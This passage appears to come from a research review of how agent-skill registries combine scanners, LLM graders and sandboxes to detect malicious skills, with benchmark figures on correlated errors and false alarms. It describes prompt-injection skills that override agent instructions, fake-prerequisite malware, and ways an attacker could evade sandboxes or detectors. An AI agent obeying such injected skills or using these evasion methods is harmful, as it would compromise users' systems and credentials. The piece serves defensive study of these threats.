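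This is some evidence that aiming a second detector at the first one's errors helps more than choosing a different developer. The models were all weak at the task, so stronger ones might behave differently. Registries are more like ReVeal, though harmful uploads are much rarer in them.

Sun and colleagues show how the models' correct answers overlap but give no error correlations. They also compared five versions of CodeLlama-13B, saved at different points in the same training run. The five versions disagreed on 1,683 of the 2,732 Devign test functions, so graders can disagree even when they come from the same company and the same model.

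### What a new prompt, company or source of evidence buys

Adding prompts for the same model improves accuracy less than adding models from other companies. In the product study, a single grader was right 88.0% of the time on average. A vote across three prompts for one model raised this to 89.9%, while a vote across three companies' models, with one prompt each, raised it to 91.8% with the same number of calls. Adding prompts to a panel of all seven models raised its accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2%, but took three times as many calls.

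Suppose these correlations applied to the earlier example of 100,000 uploads, where each detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. One grader alone would raise 1,998 false alarms. Requiring the same model to agree under a second prompt would leave about 1,080, and requiring a model from another company to agree would leave about 710. A model from another company is therefore worth using if it is about as good as the first, but it would still leave many more false alarms than the 40 that would remain if the errors were independent.

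The numbers could be quite different for code. Kohli warns that correlations may differ in code review, and both panels erred far more often than a registry's graders should err on harmless uploads. The panels' models are also older than GPT-5.5, ClawHub's grader in May 2026. If Kim and colleagues' finding holds for newer models, better graders will share more of their errors. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after 200 to 300 items, but a registry would need thousands of harmless uploads for a stable estimate, because its graders' false positives are much rarer.

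Examining different evidence can change the results much more than switching to another company's detector. *SkillVetBench* included 19 malicious skills that relied on prompt injection, text that overrides an agent's instructions. VirusTotal caught none of them, ClawHub's own scanner caught three, and an LLM grader that read the skills' instructions caught all 19. Replacing VirusTotal with another antivirus engine would probably have made little difference, because these attacks often contain no malicious code.

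Running the skill provides another kind of evidence. The companion paper, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), describes a sandbox that records an agent's commands, file changes and network traffic while it uses a skill. A skill reaches the sandbox only if both the LLM grader and a marketplace scanner have flagged it, and it counts as malicious only if the log shows harmful behaviour. If VirusTotal and ClawHub's scanner were the only scanners consulted, this agreement rule would keep at least 16 of the 19 prompt-injection skills out of the sandbox, even though these are the cases where running the skill could add new evidence.

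No study has varied the prompt, the company and the evidence separately on the same set of skills, so how much each helps with screening is partly a guess. A registry adding a second grader should probably first look for evidence that its current grader doesn't receive, such as a record of what the skill does when it runs. If both graders must read the same files, using another company's model is an easy improvement, but people should still check some of the skills that both graders pass.

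## Are skills flagged by several scanners more often harmful?

Evidence is mixed on whether agent skills flagged by several scanners are more often harmful than those flagged by one. A registry that blocks a skill only after a second scanner flags it relies on this being true. In the largest sample of skills flagged by two scanners, nearly all seem to have been harmless. In two smaller sets that people labelled, skills flagged by several scanners were harmful more often than skills flagged by one.

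### Five scanners on Skills.sh

*Context Matters*, by Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, examines Skills.sh, a marketplace that lists skills stored in GitHub repositories. Five scanners assessed 27,111 of its skills. The marketplace displays results from three of them, Agent Trust Hub, Snyk and Socket. The other two were Cisco's skill scanner and a grader that the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-5.3.

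| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,709 | 69.0% |
| One | 6,032 | 22.2% |
| Two | 1,629 | 6.0% |
| Three | 540 | 2.0% |
| Four | 168 | 0.6% |
| All five | 33 | 0.1% |

Of the 8,402 flagged skills, 72% were flagged by only one scanner, not far from the 82% that Koc and colleagues found on ClawHub. The GPT-5.3 grader also flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, and Cisco's scanner flagged 10% of the skills that the grader flagged.

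Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether joint alarms were correct by randomly sampling 3,000 skills that Cisco's scanner had rated high or critical and the GPT-5.3 grader had also flagged. They paired each skill with a repository that contained it and were able to download 2,887 of the repositories. They then used a language model to compare each skill with the project's documentation and code, and to assess whether the skill suited the project and whether the repository itself looked malicious. Only 15 of the 2,887, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

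Both scanners checked the skill without its repository, so they shared a cause of error. Viewed alone, a skill that reads a password and sends data to a server can look like theft, but it is normal in a project whose documentation describes that server.

The 0.52% figure probably underestimates the share of these skills that were malicious. A skill counted as suspicious only if it fit its repository and the repository looked malicious, so a harmful skill planted in an innocent project would not have counted. Another 121 cases had weak links to their repositories or were in immature ones. The model was also given only part of each project, at most 200 lines of the skill and its documentation and 100 lines from each of three other files. An attacker could write a convincing project around a malicious skill.

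Two researchers checked a random 20 of the repositories by hand. Two repositories had disappeared, and both researchers judged the other 18 benign. With no harmful case among 18, the harmful share could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. The missing repositories could also be more likely to be harmful than the rest, since GitHub removes malicious projects. But even if the harmful share were 15%, about 85% of the skills blocked by a registry for having these two alarms would be harmless.

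Skills flagged by several scanners could still be harmful more often than other skills. If one skill in a thousand is malicious, 0.52% would be about five times the overall rate. Holzbauer and colleagues did not run the same check on skills with one alarm or none, so their data cannot show whether this is true. The check cost about one cent per skill, so a registry could afford to run it on every alarm.

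### Two alarms from the same language model

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) presents a detector called Locate-and-Judge. It splits a skill into passages, has a small language model read them for instructions, and ranks them by how much of the model's attention each receives. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judges only the top five passages. For comparison, the researchers also had DeepSeek read each skill in full.

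They scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, and two of them reviewed 359 of the flagged ones. They agreed that 131 were malicious and 27 were false alarms. Another 80 were tools for security testing, and 121 remained in dispute. The published totals imply this breakdown of the 158 clear cases:

| Flagged by | Malicious | False alarms | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 59 | 3 | 95% |
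| Selected passages only | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Full text only | 22 | 4 | 85% |

Agreement between the two methods was informative here, even though the same language model gave both verdicts, because the methods were given different amounts of the skill's text and so made different mistakes. When given the full text, DeepSeek often missed a harmful instruction buried in pages of ordinary documentation. The passage method mostly missed one-line installation commands, because the program that splits the skill did not separate them from the surrounding text.

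Requiring both methods to flag a skill would still have been a poor choice for this pair. It would have removed 24 of the 27 false alarms but lost 72 of the 131 malicious skills, or three for each false alarm avoided. Etteib and colleagues had set a strict threshold for raising an alarm, so few false alarms remained to remove. The shares in the table are also uncertain, because more than half of the 133 skills that both methods flagged were security tools or disputed cases.

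### What ClawHub's scanners catch together

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang) audits three ClawHub scanners against human judgment. The researchers kept only skills whose latest version exactly matched an archived copy, which left 276 of the 61,990 that all three scanners had assessed. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of these, and none had flagged the other 154.

From this pool they sampled 180 skills, 100 of which no scanner had flagged. Two annotators with five and seven years of experience labelled them without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. Each sampled skill was weighted by the number of similar skills it stood for in the pool. The first three rows below are the published rates with their 95% intervals, and the last two follow from them:

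| | Skills deserving a flag that it caught | Other skills that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner | 61% (53–70%) | 19% (13–24%) |
| Static rules | 22% (17–27%) | 5% (1–8%) |
| VirusTotal | 25% (19–31%) | 15% (12–19%) |
| Any of the three | 65% | 31% |
| Any of the three, if errors were independent | 77% | 34% |

D is the number of skills, out of 276, that deserve a flag. The LLM scanner flags 0.611·D of those skills and 0.187·(276 − D) of the rest, and 67.4% of its flags are correct, so D is about 107. The figures for the other two scanners give the same number. The annotators would have flagged 24.16% of the 154 skills that no scanner flagged, or about 37. The any-alarm rule therefore misses about 37 of 107, or 35%. If the scanners' misses were independent, it would miss the product of their miss rates, 0.389 × 0.783 × 0.749, or 23%.

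Adding static rules and VirusTotal to the LLM scanner catches four or five more harmful skills but raises about 20 more false alarms. Of the roughly 25 skills that static rules or VirusTotal flagged but the LLM scanner did not, about 18% were harmful. That is no higher than the 24% among skills that no scanner flagged, although 25 skills are too few to show that the rate is really lower. If the LLM scanner here is ClawHub's own grader, which receives the other scanners' results, it may have already taken these alarms into account when it left the skills unflagged.

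The same figures give a rough answer to whether several alarms mean more than one. The three scanners raised about 115 alarms on the 70 flagged skills that deserved one and about 65 on the 52 that did not. These totals do not fix how many skills had two alarms and how many had three, but they limit the possibilities:

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Share that deserved a flag |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
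| One | 35–55% |
| Two or three | 63–87% |

On ClawHub, flags were more often justified when several scanners had flagged the same skill. This does not contradict the result from Skills.sh, because the annotators accepted flags on much broader grounds than malice. Across the whole registry, the LLM scanner rated 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious.

The audit is small, and skills unchanged since March may differ from new uploads. The 24% comes from 100 skills, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 33%. Across that range, the any-alarm rule would miss 26% to 42%, compared with 17% to 29% if the misses were independent. The scanners appear to share misses at either end of the range.

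### Alarms about different things

Two scanners can flag the same skill for unrelated reasons. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four scanners' reports on 386 marketplace skills and sorted the findings by mechanism of harm, such as manipulating the agent's instructions or running code. With each mechanism counted once per skill, 79.9% of the findings appeared in only one scanner's report. For 317 malicious skills and a partly different set of scanners, the share was 82.4%.

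One marketplace skill generates voice messages and passes an access token to a script as part of a command. Snyk's scanner rated this a serious risk to the token and recommended blocking the skill. SkillSpector reported that the skill lacked user warnings but passed it. Socket and Agent Trust Hub passed it without mentioning the token.

A registry could count a second alarm as confirmation only if both scanners gave the same reason. That would prevent two unrelated mistakes from getting a skill blocked, but it would also discard many correct pairs of alarms. Gao and colleagues found at least two mechanisms in 85.5% of the malicious skills, so two scanners can give different reasons and both be right.

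### Why scanners rank differently in different tests

A second scanner's value also depends on its accuracy, and published tests give widely different estimates of it. Three of these tests include Cisco's scanner. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, tested it on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, combined skills from 13 public sources and tested scanners on 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills from three of those sources. *The Devil Wears Markdown* used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

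| Test | Cisco scanner's setting | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Rules, any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With a small language model | 85% | 67% |
| *MalSkillBench* | Rules | 36% | 10% |
| *MalSkillBench* | With GPT-5.4-mini | 93% | 37% |
| *Malicious SkillBench* | Local analysis, only serious alerts count | 2.5% | 1.1% |

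The choice of skills can't explain the whole gap in recall. Half of the malicious skills collected for *The Devil Wears Markdown* came from *MalSkillBench*. Even if the scanner had caught 36% of that half and all of the rest, its recall would have been about 68%, well short of 91%. Counting any alert as a flag probably explains much of the gap. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, counted only high and critical alerts. They also gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction file, so it could not detect malicious code in separate scripts.

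For VirusTotal, the kind of attack matters more. It caught 21.6% of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* but 87.9% of the 703 from real attacks, which implies that it caught only about 7% of the rest. Guo, Jia and colleagues generated almost all the rest with a language model, keeping each one only after its harmful behaviour appeared in a test run. Antivirus engines had probably never scanned that code before.

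The real attacks were also very similar. Two accounts published 81% of them, and 87% delivered malware, usually by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99% of the malware-delivery skills but only three of the 33 that stole passwords or keys. It caught none of the 91 malicious skills in *AgentTrap*.

VirusTotal's false positive rate is just as hard to estimate. It flagged only four of the 4,000 harmless skills in *MalSkillBench*, but the 4,000 were popular ClawHub skills that had already passed the registry's screening, which used VirusTotal. The test was therefore probably missing some harmless skills that VirusTotal would have flagged. In Xiong and Zhang's audit, it flagged 15% of the skills that the annotators considered acceptable. The share of ClawHub skills it flags also seems to have fallen, from 36% in the data that Holzbauer and colleagues collected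 around March 2026 to 8% in the May snapshot.

The source of the harmless skills can have an equally large effect. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in each skill. When the test skills came from the same sources as the training skills, the classifier flagged 9% of the harmless ones. When they came from new sources, it caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. A single new source accounted for 293 of the 340 false alarms.

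A registry therefore can't combine two scanners' error rates from different tests. It needs to run both scanners on the same recent uploads, with the settings it intends to use. Tests on real attacks would show how the two scanners perform together against current campaigns, and tests on generated attacks would show what they might miss if attackers changed their methods.

### When agreement is weaker evidence than one alarm

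In Wang and colleagues' results, adding SkillFortify's alarm to the word classifier's weakens the evidence that a skill is malicious. SkillFortify caught 25.3% of the malicious skills from the new sources but flagged 49.9% of the harmless ones, so a skill it flagged was less likely to be malicious than one it didn't. All 272 of its false alarms came from the source that also produced most of the word classifier's. That source had 455 harmless skills, so the two detectors must have flagged at least 110 of the same ones.

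If a registry required both detectors to agree, it would catch at most 25.3% of the malicious skills and flag at least 20% of the harmless ones. An alarm from both would multiply the odds of harm by at most 1.25, compared with 1.53 for the classifier's alarm alone. Agreement helps only if, among the skills the first detector flags, the second is more likely to flag the harmful ones than the harmless ones.

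Guo, Jia and colleagues paired scanners built for software packages with tools that look for prompt injection. They expected each kind to cover only half of a skill, either the code or the instructions. Even so, about 0.8% of the malicious skills got past both OSSGadget and the prompt filter NeMo Guardrails, compared with the 0.1% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between the two tools' errors was roughly 0.2, both for misses and for false positives. Skill length may be one cause, since a longer skill gives both tools more to flag.

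The researchers also required three detectors to agree: a scanner designed for skills, a package scanner and a prompt-injection tool. The best combinations flagged about 36% of malicious skills and 1.2% to 1.6% of harmless ones. When all three detectors in one of these combinations flagged a skill, the odds that it was malicious rose by a factor of 22 to 30. A flag from just one of the two skill scanners, Sentry's or Tencent's, raised the odds by a factor of only 4 to 6.

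Skills flagged by this kind of agreement were more likely to be harmful, but requiring it missed nearly two-thirds of the malicious skills. If one upload in a thousand were harmful, the requirement would raise the harmful share of flagged skills from about 0.5% to between 2% and 3%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because Guo, Jia and colleagues used the same skills to choose the best combinations and to measure their performance.

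### Does running the skill give different evidence?

Even a good scanner will miss some attacks if it only reads files. For example, the scanner in *Scan Before You Install* (2026) can't analyse code that a skill downloads or assembles while running. Running the skill in a sandbox can reveal what such code does.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* tested how much this adds. The researchers gave the same group of language models four different sets of evidence about the 140 test skills:

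| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 54 | 21 |
| Content and static rules | 28 | 3 |
| Content and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record removed at least 16 of the 21 false alarms and recovered at least nine of the 26 missed skills. Static findings alone removed even more false alarms but cut the number of catches almost in half. When the final system added them to the sandbox record, it caught five more skills and wrongly flagged the same five as before.

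These results show that the sandbox record is useful, but they are weaker evidence on whether its errors are independent of other scanners' errors. The same models used the record in their reasoning, so there was no separate sandbox verdict to compare. The record also included another model's judgement of the skill. Claude Opus 4.8 ran each skill with instructions not to do anything dangerous. When it found a harmful instruction, it skipped the step and wrote down why, and the system could count that note as evidence. The record may have helped simply because Claude was better at recognising harmful instructions than the Qwen models that gave the verdicts.

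The choice of test skills may also have favoured the sandbox. Most of the skills from *MalSkillBench* would already have shown their harmful behaviour in a sandbox. An attacker could write a skill that waits for a certain date or for real passwords before acting. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, each skill ran once, for at most five minutes, and such an attack could easily wait longer.

Even with a sandbox, harmless skills can trigger an alarm because they resemble malware. One of the five false alarms was a research tool. Its instructions include a command that downloads and runs an installer from its vendor, and its code sends a key to the service it uses. The sandbox score was below the threshold for malware, and one of the system's findings was that the installer was benign, but the final verdict was still malicious. Static rules would probably flag the same installation command.

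In a registry where one upload in a thousand is harmful, these error rates mean that only about 1% of flagged skills would be harmful. The sandbox's results would therefore work better as evidence for reviewers than as grounds for automatic blocking. Guo, Jia and colleagues cite a rate of more than 500 submissions a day on major platforms. Running 500 skills for five minutes each would take about 42 hours, which two sandboxes working in parallel could handle in a day. A registry could then run every upload in a sandbox, including those that all its other scanners had passed.
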